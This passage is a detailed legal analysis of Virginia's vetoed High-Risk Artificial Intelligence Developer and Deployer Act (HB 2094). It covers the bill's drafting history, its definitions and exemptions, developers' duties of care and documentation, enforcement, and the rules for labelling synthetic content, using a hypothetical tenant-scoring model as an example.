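# What Virginia's HB 2094 would have required of AI developers

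## The bill, its sponsor and the AI systems it covered

House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a bill in the 2025 session of Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly. It would have regulated businesses that build or use artificial intelligence to make decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other matters of similar weight. It was mainly aimed at algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when a company's use of AI unlawfully treats or affects people differently on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race, age or disability. Companies that build such systems would have owed consumers a "reasonable duty of care" against that risk and would have had to give their business customers a set of documents. Some would also have had to make synthetic content (material that algorithms generate or significantly modify) identifiable as synthetic.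 Both chambers passed the bill in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, so these duties, due to begin on 1 July 2026, never took effect.

### Maldonado and the 2024 bill

The sponsor, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, is a Democrat who represents a Northern Virginia district in the House of Delegates, the lower chamber. Virginia DHCD's *Delegate Michelle Maldonado*, an official biography from the state housing department, describes her as a former technology lawyer who founded and chairs the legislature's bipartisan Technology & Innovation Caucus. She worked at AOL early in her career and later started her own company, according to an interview by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare and Beyond* (2025).

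Maldonado gave her reasons in January 2025, in Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia*. She wanted "guardrails and frameworks that are flexible and breathable", so that the law would not stifle innovation. She rejected leaving AI to the market, which she said was the mistake made with social media. Youngkin had already issued an executive order on AI standards, but she wanted rules that "don't expire depending on who's in office". She had also worked for some years with legislators from Colorado, Connecticut and other states on common language, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Much of what she told the paper was about personal data in training sets, which was the subject of other bills, rather than the high-risk decisions covered by HB 2094.

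HB 2094 grew out of a bill its sponsor had introduced a year earlier, HB 747, the *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024). HB 747 covered AI systems specifically intended to autonomously make, or be a "controlling factor" in, decisions affecting access to credit, criminal justice, education, employment, health care, housing or insurance. It did not define "controlling factor", and it also had rules for generative AI that applied whether or not anyone used the system for such a decision. On 31 January 2024, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) wrote to a Virginia House subcommittee asking it to remove insurance from the bill, arguing that the bill would create standards parallel to the insurance code and inconsistent with it.

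On 5 February 2024 the House technology committee proposed a substitute (a full replacement text), the Virginia General Assembly's *High-risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024), and then held the bill over to 2025 by voice vote. LegiScan's *VA HB747* (2024) shows no later action, and the bill died in committee.

Its contents survived through Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a study body of legislators. Maldonado was a member of the commission and of the four-person AI subcommittee that reviewed her own bill. At the subcommittee's September meeting, she called the bill "industry agnostic" and said she meant to adjust the definitions, according to the commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024). The chair asked staff to try merging it with a bill by Senator Lashrecse Aird on public bodies' use of AI, but by December there were again two drafts, one for government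 and one for the private sector. According to the commission's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024), Maldonado planned to add a clearer duty of care for developers, a chance to cure violations, and external audits. The audits did not reach the final text. The report also says stakeholders complained that they could not always tell when a software package contained AI.

The full commission endorsed HB 747 only "in concept" on 3 December 2024. The Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *JCOTS Bills* defines that label as meaning a draft "still actively being modified". The Virginia Mercury reported a month later that the commission backed Maldonado's legislation, but the commission had endorsed the idea more than any specific wording.

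Maldonado prefiled HB 2094 on 7 January 2025. The roll calls in *HB2094* (2025), a page of the nonprofit Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), were close throughout. Two House committees each adopted their own substitute and advanced the bill 12 to 10. The House took the second substitute, added amendments from Maldonado, and passed the bill 51 to 47 on 4 February. A Senate committee replaced the text again on 12 February. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that Maldonado told that committee every stakeholder who had approached its members had got something out of the bill and had failed to get something into it. The Senate passed its version 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House gave the bill final passage the next day by accepting that version 52 to 46. On 2 April the House sustained the governor's veto.

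### Developers, deployers, consumers and decisions

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) is the enrolled bill, the final text that went to the governor. It defined a *developer* as anyone doing business in Virginia who builds a high-risk AI system available to deployers or consumers in the state, or who intentionally and substantially modifies such a system. It defined a *deployer* as anyone doing business in Virginia who uses such a system to make a consequential decision there.

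The word "deployers" in the first definition was a late addition, made in the Senate substitute. The text introduced in the Virginia General Assembly in January 2025 referred only to systems "provided to consumers". Read literally, that would have excluded vendors whose only customers are landlords or banks, and most of the vendors the bill was about fit that description.

A company could also become a developer by making an *intentional and substantial modification* to a system that someone else had built. This meant a deliberate change that created a new material risk of algorithmic discrimination. For general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and fit into many products, it was enough that the change altered the model's purpose, created a new reasonably foreseeable risk or affected the model's compliance. Ordinary customisation by a deployer did not count if it had a legitimate business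 reason, stayed within the tool's purpose and did not materially change the risk of discrimination. Changes that a system made by continuing to learn did not count either, provided the deployer or its contractor had planned for them and covered them in the first impact assessment, a written review of risks that the deployer had to complete before using the system.

A *consumer* was a Virginia resident "acting only in an individual or household context". A *consequential decision* was one with a material legal, or similarly significant, effect on whether a consumer receives or is denied one of nine things:

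- parole, probation, a pardon or other release from incarceration or court supervision
- enrolment in education or an education opportunity
- access to employment
- a financial or lending service
- access to health care services
- housing
- insurance
- marital status
- a legal service

The introduced text also covered decisions about "the cost or terms of" these things. The Virginia General Assembly's House substitute of 27 January dropped those words and later versions did not restore them, although the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) still listed them in its summary of the bill. Without them, the definition covers a model that refuses someone a flat, but probably not one that sets a higher rent for the same person.

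Parole is an odd item on the list because the bill's definition of "person" excluded governments. A state parole board therefore could not have been a deployer, and a vendor that sold only to parole boards would have been hard to describe as a developer. Aird's separate bill covered public bodies.

### The coverage test

The bill's requirements applied only to "high-risk" AI systems, and it defined an AI system as one based on machine learning. A points table that a landlord wrote by hand would not qualify, even if it produced harsh results.

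The system then had to be "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in making one. The enrolled text did not specify whose intention counted. The law firm Alston & Bird took it to be the developer's, so the bill might not cover a system whose developer never meant it for a high-risk purpose, even if a customer used it for one. The firm thought that Colorado's 2024 law, the one most similar to HB 2094, could cover a system based on its actual use, regardless of what its developer intended.

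A *substantial factor* was an AI output that could alter the outcome of a decision and served as its principal basis. *Principal basis* meant using the output to decide without (i) human involvement, such as review or intervention, or (ii) "meaningful consideration by a human". This standard was harder to meet than Colorado's. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* pointed out that in Colorado an AI system could be a substantial factor merely by assisting in the decision. Virginia's substantial-factor test came close to repeating the definition's other test, autonomous decision-making, because a decision that no human reviews is already more or less autonomous.

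The second route could add cases in which an employee approves every recommendation without reading it, but that depends on how one reads the "or". If the absence of either element is enough, the system is covered, since a human was involved but gave the matter no meaningful consideration. If both elements must be absent, the employee's approval takes the system outside the definition. The bill's rule of construction favours the wider reading, because it required courts to construe consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly.

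A system that passed this far could still drop out because of the task it was meant for. The bill excluded systems intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity already completed
- detect decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier patterns
- perform a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision

The last of these is the widest, because a vendor could say that almost any scoring tool only prepares for someone else's assessment. HB 747 had allowed the item on patterns only where the tool was not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. HB 2094 left out that safeguard.

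Finally, the bill listed 19 excluded technologies. Most are uncontroversial: calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, databases, data storage, networking, domain registration, website loading, web caching, web hosting, firewalls, spam and robocall filters, and anti-virus, anti-malware and cybersecurity tools. The list included AI-enabled video games from the start, and the House substitute added autonomous vehicles. The bill also excluded anti-fraud technology unless it used facial recognition, which the bill distinguished from checking a known person's face against that person's own documents.

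The final exclusion covered chatbots. The definition left out technology that talks with consumers in natural language to give information, answer questions, or make referrals and recommendations, if it was subject to an acceptable use policy prohibiting discriminatory or unlawful content. The introduced version used the phrase "discriminatory or harmful". The exclusion required such a policy but set no test of whether it worked.

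### A tenant-scoring model and two landlords

Suppose a vendor trains a model on past tenancies and sells it to two landlords in Virginia. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Landlord A's software rejects everyone below 60 without anyone reading their applications. Landlord B's manager reads every application, looks at the references, and sometimes rents to people who scored 45.

Housing is on the list and the applicants are consumers. If coverage depends on how the system is used, the system is high-risk for A because the score is the principal basis of a refusal, and A is a deployer. At B, a human gives each file real consideration, so the same score is not a substantial factor and the act does not cover B. The vendor would then be the developer of a high-risk system in its sale to A but not in its sale to B, depending on office practices it cannot see when it signs the contract.

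The words "specifically intended" suggest instead that whether a system is high-risk depends on the product. When it sells the system, the vendor knows what it built, what it advertised and what the contract allows. If it ships the model with an automatic-rejection setting and sells it as a way to save staff time, the system is high-risk in both sales. Landlord B would then be a deployer too, despite reading every file, because B uses a high-risk system in making a housing decision. If the contract and manual instead require a person to weigh each application, the vendor has a good argument that the system is not high-risk for anyone. If that argument succeeds, Landlord A is not a deployer either, even if A ignores the manual, because a deployer is someone who uses a high-risk system. The act would then do nothing for the rejected applicant. A vendor that says nothing about use is in the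 hardest position, since a court would have to infer its intention from the design.

The developer's duties did not require the vendor to check afterwards what A was doing. A cautious vendor would have supplied the documents to both landlords, while a less cautious one would only have put a human-review clause in its contract. The Electronic Privacy Information Center raised roughly this concern in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025), complaining that companies could decide for themselves that the bill did not apply to them.

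### Two unclear definitions

The enrolled text defined a substantial factor as one that "uses the principal basis" for making a decision. This looks like a drafting slip, since a factor cannot use a basis. The introduced text and the House substitute both had "is the principal basis", and "uses" appears in the Virginia General Assembly's Senate substitute of 12 February. The next sentence of the definition refers to AI output "used as the principal basis", and both WilmerHale and Alston & Bird read the clause as if it still said "is". The wording would probably have made little difference, though a defendant's lawyer could have raised it.

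A more serious doubt is whether the bill would have protected job applicants. It listed "access to employment" among consequential decisions, but its definition of consumer excluded anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". WilmerHale concluded that this created a carve-out for employers using AI. Ogletree, an employment law firm, argued that an applicant is still a private individual looking for work for personal reasons and so remains a consumer, whereas an employee whose productivity the employer scores may not be one. No court had to decide between these readings, but Ogletree's is better, because WilmerHale's, read broadly, would leave "access to employment" with almost no effect. The drafting history also supports Ogletree. The list originally said "employment", and the House substitute narrowed it to "access to employment", which fits a law that protects applicants but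 not existing employees.

### Exemptions that mattered to developers

Several industries on the list of decisions were largely outside the act, and some of the exemptions extended to their suppliers.

The act would have considered banks, credit unions, mortgage lenders and savings institutions, along with their affiliates, subsidiaries and service providers, compliant if a state or federal regulator had jurisdiction over them under published guidance or rules on high-risk AI. A company selling a credit model to a bank might have qualified as a service provider, but the wording does not make clear whether the regulator needed jurisdiction over the vendor or only the bank. The provision also ends mid-sentence, with the words "and such guidance or regulations". The parallel clause for insurers requires that the guidance help prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the drafters may have meant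 the same for banks.

Insurers got most of what NAMIC had asked for in 2024. The act would have exempted an insurer supervised by Virginia's State Corporation Commission or a comparable federal body, if that regulator could examine the insurer under rules on unfair discrimination or suitable AI guidance. The exemption expressly included systems developed "by or for" the insurer, which made it valuable to vendors.

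The health care exemption was narrower for developers. It covered anyone who provides or facilitates telehealth. It also covered entities subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA when they offered AI recommendations that a health care provider must act to implement, or used AI for administration, quality measurement, security or internal cost and performance. These entities include hospitals and health plans, but usually not firms that only sell them software.

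The bill exempted developers whose systems a federal agency had approved, certified or cleared, or whose systems met federal standards at least substantially equivalent to the bill's requirements. Approval by a body that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises, such as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also counted. The bill also exempted systems acquired for the federal government, except those used in employment or housing decisions.

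A broader clause preserved every company's ability to do certain things, including to "provide a product or service specifically requested by a consumer". Read literally, that might cover any loan or lease. Two provisions worked against such a broad reading. Courts were to construe exemptions narrowly, and a company claiming an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could have enforced the act. If the office had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, it could have used a civil investigative demand to compel a company to hand over information, and it could have asked a circuit court for an injunction. The civil penalty would have been up to $1,000 for a violation and $1,000 to $10,000 for a wilful one, plus attorney fees, expenses and costs. Alston & Bird put Colorado's maximum at $20,000 per violation.

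Each violation counted separately, so Ogletree warned that penalties could add up quickly where a system affected many people. That risk is clearer for deployers, who owed notices to individual consumers, than for developers, who mostly owed documents to business customers. The bill did not specify how to count violations. If a court counted by sale, the vendor in the example would have faced at most $2,000 for failing to give two landlords their documents, or $20,000 if the failure was wilful.

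Before suing, the attorney general would have had to consult the company and determine whether it could cure the violation. If it could, the attorney general could have offered it 45 days to do so, but would not have been required to. In deciding, the attorney general would have had to consider the number of violations, the company's size and business, the likelihood of injury to the public, safety, and whether human or technical error probably caused the violation.

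A company that discovered its own violation through red-teaming (adversarial testing) or some other method would have had a separate defence. Within 45 days, it would have had to fix the violation, notify the attorney general and supply evidence that it had mitigated any harm. It would also have had to comply with the rest of the act.

People harmed by a violation could not have sued under the act. In November 2025, Maldonado was still wary of a private right to sue, telling Fisher Phillips "we have to be careful", though she thought it might suit some cases, such as chatbot companions for minors. The bill would have left existing causes of action intact, and complying with it would not have protected a company from them. An applicant whom Landlord A rejected, for example, could still have brought a claim under existing discrimination law. Alston & Bird expected that plaintiffs might also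 use the act indirectly, by citing it in negligence suits as evidence of what reasonable care required.

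## The duty of care and the documents owed to customers

Section 59.1-608 of the enrolled bill contained the developer's duties and two presumptions that would have helped a company defend itself.

### The duty of care

The Virginia General Assembly's enrolled text required each developer to "use a reasonable duty of care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The phrase is awkward because lawyers normally treat a duty of care as an obligation and reasonable care as the standard for meeting it. Colorado's act requires "reasonable care", according to the text reprinted in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2025). *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, interpreted Virginia's phrase to mean reasonable care, and a court probably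 would have too. On that reading, a developer had to take sensible precautions but did not have to guarantee that its system never discriminated.

Maldonado's 2024 bill, HB 747, originally required only deployers to use reasonable care. HB 2094, as introduced in January 2025, extended the duty to distributors, meaning companies other than the developer that made an AI system available in the market. It also required distributors to withdraw, disable or recall any system they had reason to think broke the rules. A reseller would therefore have owed consumers more than the developer did. The House substitute of 27 January removed distributors from the bill and gave developers the same duty as deployers.

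The Virginia Senate's substitute of 12 February limited the developer's duty to risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses". Colorado's 2024 act has the same limit. Deployers remained responsible for any known or reasonably foreseeable risk. According to VPAP, the House passed another substitute between the 27 January and 12 February versions, so some of the changes in the Senate text may have originated in that version.

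The limit would have excluded foreseeable misuse from the duty of care. Suppose the vendor in the tenant-scoring example licenses its model only for new rental applications. A landlord then uses the scores to decide whose lease to renew, or an employer uses them to screen job applicants. The vendor might easily have foreseen both uses, but the duty would not have covered any discrimination that resulted.

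The word "and" is also ambiguous. If a use had to be both intended and contracted, a vendor could market its product widely and still reduce its duty by writing a narrow contract. But a court could have read the phrase to cover uses that were either intended or contracted. The bill's instruction to construe consumer protections broadly supports this reading.

### What the customer would have received

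HB 2094 would have barred a developer from offering, selling, leasing or giving a high-risk system to a deployer or another developer unless it made the required documents available. Because the ban covered offers, the documents would have had to be ready before any sale. A link would probably have been enough, because the bill only required the developer to make the documents "available".

The table lists the documents, with an example of what the tenant-scoring vendor might have given Landlord A, whose software automatically rejects applicants who score below 60. The details about the model are invented.

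| What the bill required | What the vendor might have supplied |
|---|---|
| Intended uses, purpose and benefits | The model ranks applicants for private tenancies by how likely they are to pay the rent, which saves staff time. |
| Known limitations and discrimination risks | The training records include few people without a US credit history. Scores for them are less accurate, which could disadvantage recent immigrants. |
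| How the developer evaluated performance and the mitigation of discrimination | Accuracy on tenancies outside the training data, and rejection rates for different groups at a cut-off of 60. |
| Measures to mitigate discrimination | The vendor removed ZIP codes from the inputs because they closely tracked race. |
| Intended outputs | A score from 0 to 100, with an explanation of what the numbers mean. |
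| How to use, not use and monitor the system | Do not use the scores for lease renewals or hiring. Compare rejection rates between groups every three months. |
| Anything else reasonably necessary to understand the outputs and monitor for discrimination | A guide to the most common reasons for a low score. |
| Papers that enable the deployer to complete its impact assessment | A system card, the vendor's own pre-deployment assessment and its risk management policy. |

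The bill's own list is longer and includes the evaluation, the mitigation measures and the instructions twice, in slightly different words, because HB 2094 kept the list from HB 747 and added another. The overlap matters most for mitigation, because the older item covered only risks that the developer "knows" arise from use of the system, while the newer one also covered reasonably foreseeable risks. A developer would have had to meet the wider requirement. HB 2094 also narrowed one item. HB 747 would have required developers to describe how they evaluated the system for "validity and explainability", but HB 2094 covered only performance and the mitigation of discrimination.

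None of these items set a minimum standard. A developer would have had to describe its evaluation, but the bill did not prescribe a test, a maximum error rate or an acceptable difference between groups. A developer that had run one weak test could have met that requirement by describing the test accurately. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which requires each high-risk system itself to meet standards on matters such as accuracy and data governance. Under the Virginia bill, only the general duty of care could have made poor testing a violation.

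A system card describes a whole AI product, including the safeguards around the model. The earlier 2025 drafts had referred to "model cards", which usually describe only the model. Whichever format the developer chose, the documents had to enable the deployer to complete its impact assessment. Landlord A's assessment would have had to list the categories of input data, the outputs and the performance metrics, and analyse whether the system was valid and reliable. A landlord could do little of this without the vendor's help.

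HB 747 had required the developer to share everything in its possession that the deployer reasonably needed for the assessment. HB 2094 required documents only "to the extent feasible and necessary", but also said they "shall enable" the deployer to complete the assessment. These phrases would have conflicted when a developer had few records, because the developer would have relied on the first and the deployer on the second.

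After an intentional and substantial modification, the developer had 90 days to update its documents. That deadline made sense in the introduced bill, which also gave deployers 90 days after a significant update to complete a new impact assessment. Later drafts required the deployer to finish the assessment before using the update, but left the developer's deadline unchanged. Landlord A might therefore have needed the vendor's revised documents up to 90 days before they were due. The landlord could have delayed the update or insisted on an earlier date in the contract.

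### Training data and integrators

The introduced bill would have required developers to give customers a description of their training-data governance measures, including how they examined whether their sources were suitable and possibly biased, and what they did about any bias. The House substitute of 27 January reduced this to a "high level summary" of how the developer had evaluated its data sources for bias and applied mitigations. The Senate substitute and the enrolled bill had no training-data item.

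A vendor might still have had to mention its data if, for example, it knew that gaps in its tenancy records made the scores unreliable for immigrants, because that would have been a known limitation. But the customer would have depended on the vendor to notice the problem. Under the bill as introduced, a landlord could have learned that all the records came from one city and asked whether the model would work elsewhere, even if the vendor had never considered the question.

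Legislators also removed integrators from the bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on the development, deployment and use of high-risk artificial intelligence* lists four regulated roles in the introduced version: developers, deployers, integrators and distributors. An integrator was a company that knowingly built someone else's AI system into its own software and put that software on the market. A property-management company that added the tenant score to its letting software would be one. The introduced version required integrators to adopt a policy limiting use of the system to reduce known discrimination risks, and to give deployers the system's name, the developer's contact details and a summary of any changes the integrator had made.

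Under the introduced text, developers owed their documents only to deployers and other developers, so an integrator had to write a policy about known risks without any right to the documents that described them. The House substitute fixed this by requiring developers to give the documents to integrators, who then had to pass them on to deployers. An integrator that substantially modified a system would have become its developer with respect to those changes.

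By 12 February the bill no longer included the role, which made it simpler but left the software company's position unclear. The company would have been a developer if it had substantially modified the model. If it merely displayed the vendor's score, it might have been neither a developer nor a deployer, and nothing would have expressly required it to pass the documents on. The vendor might still have owed them to the landlord, on the argument that it had "otherwise" provided the system through the software company, but a careful landlord would have asked the vendor directly.

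### Secrecy and other limits on disclosure

The final version of HB 2094 would have let developers withhold trade secrets, information whose release might weaken security, and other confidential or proprietary information protected by state or federal law. The earlier HB 747 protected only trade secrets, and the Virginia General Assembly's 2024 substitute added confidential and proprietary information. HB 2094, as introduced, again protected only trade secrets. The House substitute of 27 January extended this to confidential information of any kind, a protection a company might have claimed for almost any internal document. The final version narrowed this considerably by requiring that state or federal law protect the information.

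The tenant-scoring vendor could probably have kept its model weights secret. Its test results are a harder case because they might have commercial value, but Landlord A would need at least a summary to understand the risks. The enrolled bill required a company that withheld or redacted information under an exemption to notify "the subject of disclosure" and give its reasons. The phrase is unclear, but it presumably means whoever should have received the information. The bill as introduced did not require this notice. A landlord who doubted the reasons could only have complained to the attorney general.

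The documentation rules also had limits for some companies. For example, a large landlord that built a scoring model for its own use would not have had to write the developer's documents unless it supplied the model to an unaffiliated deployer or another law required them. It would still have had to complete a deployer's impact assessment.

Where several developers contributed directly to one system, each would have been responsible only for its own contribution. The Senate substitute added the word "directly," probably to exclude remote suppliers, such as the maker of a general-purpose model that the vendor had adapted. The wording does not quite do this, because the provision limits the duties of the developers it covers. A remote supplier that counted as a developer would not have had that protection. Most remote suppliers would have had no developer duties anyway, because they did not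 specifically intend their models for consequential decisions.

A deployer that intentionally and substantially modified a system would have had to comply with the developer's documentation rules. CSIS concludes that such a deployer "becomes a developer for the purpose of the law", but the practical effect would often have been small because those rules included an exception for companies that use only their own systems. A landlord that retrained a model for its own buildings could have argued that it owed no developer's documents until it passed the new version to someone else.

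### The presumption of reasonable care

In a case brought by the attorney general, a developer that had complied with "the requirements of this section" would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The duty of care is itself one of those requirements, so the provision looks circular. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, a law firm's comparison of Virginia and Colorado, criticizes Colorado's version for the same reason, asking who needs the presumption after already complying with the duty to use reasonable care.

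The objection is right on a literal reading, but courts generally try to give every provision some effect. A Virginia court would probably have taken "requirements" to mean the other duties in the section, mainly the documents and their updates. Faegre Drinker described the presumption in roughly this way. Under that reading, the court would start by assuming that a company with complete paperwork had been careful.

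Under the House substitute of 27 January, the deployers' presumption also depended on an independent bias and governance audit, which the developer had to commission from a list of auditors that the attorney general approved. The developer's own presumption had no such condition, and the enrolled bill removed it for deployers too.

A case over a missing document would have been fairly simple, because the attorney general would have had to show only that the company was a developer of a high-risk system and had offered or supplied it without that document. A duty-of-care case would have been harder, because the attorney general would have had to identify a known or foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination, connect it to an intended and contracted use, and show that the developer's precautions were inadequate. Ogletree Deakins warned that biased outcomes might create liability even if a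 company did not intend to discriminate. That is plausible, but a biased outcome alone would not have proved that a developer lacked reasonable care.

The presumption may have added less to this burden than its name suggests, because a plaintiff normally has to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway. It might mainly have affected which cases the attorney general chose to bring. The bill did not specify how much evidence would rebut the presumption.

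The presumption would have mattered most when a developer discovered a problem after the sale. Suppose the vendor gave Landlord A complete documents, and a year later its own tests show that the model wrongly rejects many disabled applicants, but it doesn't tell Landlord A. The 90-day update rule would not have applied because the vendor had not modified the model. New customers would have been entitled to documents that mentioned the problem, since it was now a known risk, but no provision expressly required the vendor to warn Landlord A. The attorney general could have argued that reasonable care required a warning and used the test results to rebut the presumption. But the office would first have had to obtain those results, and the vendor could have redacted trade secrets from its answer to a civil investigative demand if it gave that as the reason.

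### The presumption for voluntary frameworks

The bill also presumed that a high-risk system met "related requirements" of the section if it conformed to a recognised risk management framework, and it named two such frameworks. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

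It is not obvious how a system could conform to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify products against it. Auditors can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers the organisation's management processes and does not establish that a particular tenant-scoring model is fair. The bill did not specify who would decide whether a system conformed or what evidence they would need.

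The presumption also covered systems that conformed to "parts" of a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon interprets this as a separate presumption for each requirement that has a corresponding provision in the framework. A vendor that followed NIST's advice on testing, for example, could claim the presumption for its evaluation documents but not for its instructions to customers. This limit is sensible, but a court would have had to decide which provisions matched which requirements, and whether good internal records could excuse a vendor that never gave them to the customer. Such records probably should not have excused the vendor, since the documents were meant to inform the customer.

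Developers could also use any other "nationally or internationally recognized" framework. The bill did not require that framework to be as strict as the act, although it did require this of the alternative frameworks deployers could use for their risk management policies. The wording goes back to the 2024 substitute for HB 747, which referred to "artificial intelligence standards" without naming any.

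CSIS considers the presumption business-friendly and broader than its European counterpart. Under the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 can cover only part of one duty, which is to have a quality management system, and members of the European standards bodies told CSIS they were unsure it would work even for that. In Colorado, following a framework could help a company establish a defence, but the company also had to discover and cure the violation.

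A company could have tried to combine Virginia's two presumptions by arguing that its system conformed to a framework and therefore met the documentation requirements, and that meeting those requirements meant it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could have challenged any step, for instance by showing that the framework did not address the requirement at issue. The easiest challenge would often have been to show that the customer never received a particular document.

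### Colorado's original developer duties

Colorado's act, as first passed in 2024, had a similar duty of care and similar customer documents, but it required more disclosure. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, developers had to publish the types of high-risk system they had built and how they managed the risk of discrimination. They also had to give deployers a summary of the training data. If a developer identified a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination after distributing a system, it had to notify deployers and the attorney general. In the example of the disabled applicants, the Colorado act would have required the vendor to tell Landlord A.

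Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, also noted that the bill lacked public disclosures and direct reports to the attorney general, in an analysis the Transparency Coalition quotes in *Victory in Virginia*. A tenant whom Landlord A rejected in Virginia would have had no right to see the vendor's documents, and the attorney general could have demanded them only if they were relevant to an investigation. Colorado's attorney general could ask for a developer's documents without an open investigation.

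Virginia's bill dropped Colorado's separate statement on harmful or inappropriate uses, but it would still have required developers to describe how a customer should "not" use the system. Shook, Hardy & Bacon also counts the loss of this information among the differences, but the loss is smaller than it looks.

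## Identifying AI-generated content

HB 2094 would have required developers of high-risk AI systems that generate images, audio or video to make that material identifiable as synthetic. In the version that passed, this requirement would have covered very few products. Maldonado's first proposal, a year earlier, would have regulated almost every generative system supplied in Virginia.

### From all generative systems to a few

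The generative AI standards in HB 747, as introduced in the Virginia General Assembly in January 2024, applied to any company that built or substantially modified a generative system on or after 1 October 2024 and supplied it to a consumer or business in the state.

The company could have used only datasets subject to "data governance" measures, including checks for bias. It would also have had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and likely use, the harm it had caused or might cause to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and how vulnerable those people were. The assessment would also have had to consider whether they could opt out and how easily the results could be reversed.

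The hardest requirement was that each system achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The bill defined none of these terms. In AI research, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Corrigibility is the degree to which people can correct, retrain or shut down a system without the system obstructing them. Safety, used more loosely, usually means a low risk of serious harm. HB 747 called for extensive testing and evaluation by independent experts but set no passing standard. No developer can fully explain how a large language model arrives at a given sentence, so a strict court might have found every such model insufficiently interpretable, while a lenient one might have accepted the industry norm.

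The version of HB 2094 introduced in the Virginia General Assembly in January 2025 would have required developers to mark synthetic content. The duty applied to any high-risk system, "including a general purpose artificial intelligence model", that generated or manipulated such content. The quoted phrase could mean that every general-purpose model counted as high-risk for this duty, or that the duty covered such a model only if it was specifically intended for consequential decisions. The second reading fits the bill's definitions better, but it makes the phrase nearly redundant.

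The House substitute of 27 January referred to "a generative artificial intelligence system", which looks like a return to the scope of HB 747, but later in the same sentence it called the product "such high-risk artificial intelligence system". It also still defined a developer as a company that builds or modifies a high-risk system, so a company that made only an image generator could have argued that it was not a developer. HB 747 had avoided this problem by including makers of generative systems in its definition.

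The Senate draft of 12 February removed the doubt by inserting "high-risk" before "generative". It also limited the duty to systems that generate or "substantially" modify synthetic content. The enrolled bill kept both changes.

### What the final duty required

The Virginia General Assembly's enrolled text required that consumers be able to identify and detect the outputs with industry-standard tools or tools provided by the developer. The two January drafts required "marked" outputs and did not mention tools. A visible label would probably have satisfied the final version, as would a hidden signal with a free web page for checking it. However, someone who has no reason to doubt a video is unlikely to check it for a hidden signal.

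A developer could have used a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people usually do not notice. It could also have attached provenance metadata, a record in the file of where the content came from and how it has changed. Metadata can carry more information than a watermark, but it is lost in a screenshot, and some websites remove it from uploaded files. A watermark is harder to lose by accident, although heavy editing can damage it. Consumers also normally need the right detector to find it. Many developers would probably have used both methods.

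The developer had to apply the identification when the system generated the output. The bill as introduced had allowed the developer to wait until someone other than the creator first encountered the content. The earlier deadline suits developers reasonably well, since they control generation but often not publication. The bill did not require the identification to survive editing, and it did not prohibit customers from removing it. A deployer that substantially modified a system took on some of the developer's duties, but not this one.

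Outputs also had to comply with "any applicable accessibility requirements" as far as reasonably feasible. The bill created no accessibility standard of its own, so this requirement would have depended on other disability law. The drafters seem to have misplaced a phrase. In the introduced version, outputs had to be detectable "as synthetic digital content". In the enrolled bill, "as synthetic content" appears in the accessibility clause, and the main clause requires that consumers be able to identify outputs without specifying as what. A court would almost certainly have supplied the missing words.

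A lighter rule would have applied to audio, images and video in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The developer would still have had to identify the content, but only in a way that did not hinder people's enjoyment of it. A hidden watermark would have met this condition.

The bill exempted six kinds of output altogether:

- content that consists exclusively of text
- content published to inform the public on a matter of public interest
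- content unlikely to mislead a reasonable person
- outputs of a system that assists with standard editing
- outputs of a system that does not substantially alter "the input data provided by the developer"
- outputs of a system used, as the law authorises, to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime

The word "or" joins the first three items, so each is sufficient alone. The bill therefore exempted all pure text, even though its definition of synthetic content included text "to the extent practicable". The public-interest exemption was not limited to text. Read literally, it could have covered even a realistic synthetic video in a news report.

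Some of these exemptions would have been difficult to use. When a system generates a video, the developer usually cannot know whether a customer will publish it as news or use it in a satirical programme. Since the developer would have had to act when the video was generated, the safest course would have been to identify all output as AI-generated.

### Three cases

The developer of a general image generator would have had no duty to identify its pictures as AI-generated. The bill would not have classed the generator as high-risk, because it is not specifically intended to decide who gets a job or a loan. This would have been true even if a customer used it to fake a photograph of a politician taking a bribe, which is the kind of content most people have in mind when they ask for AI labels.

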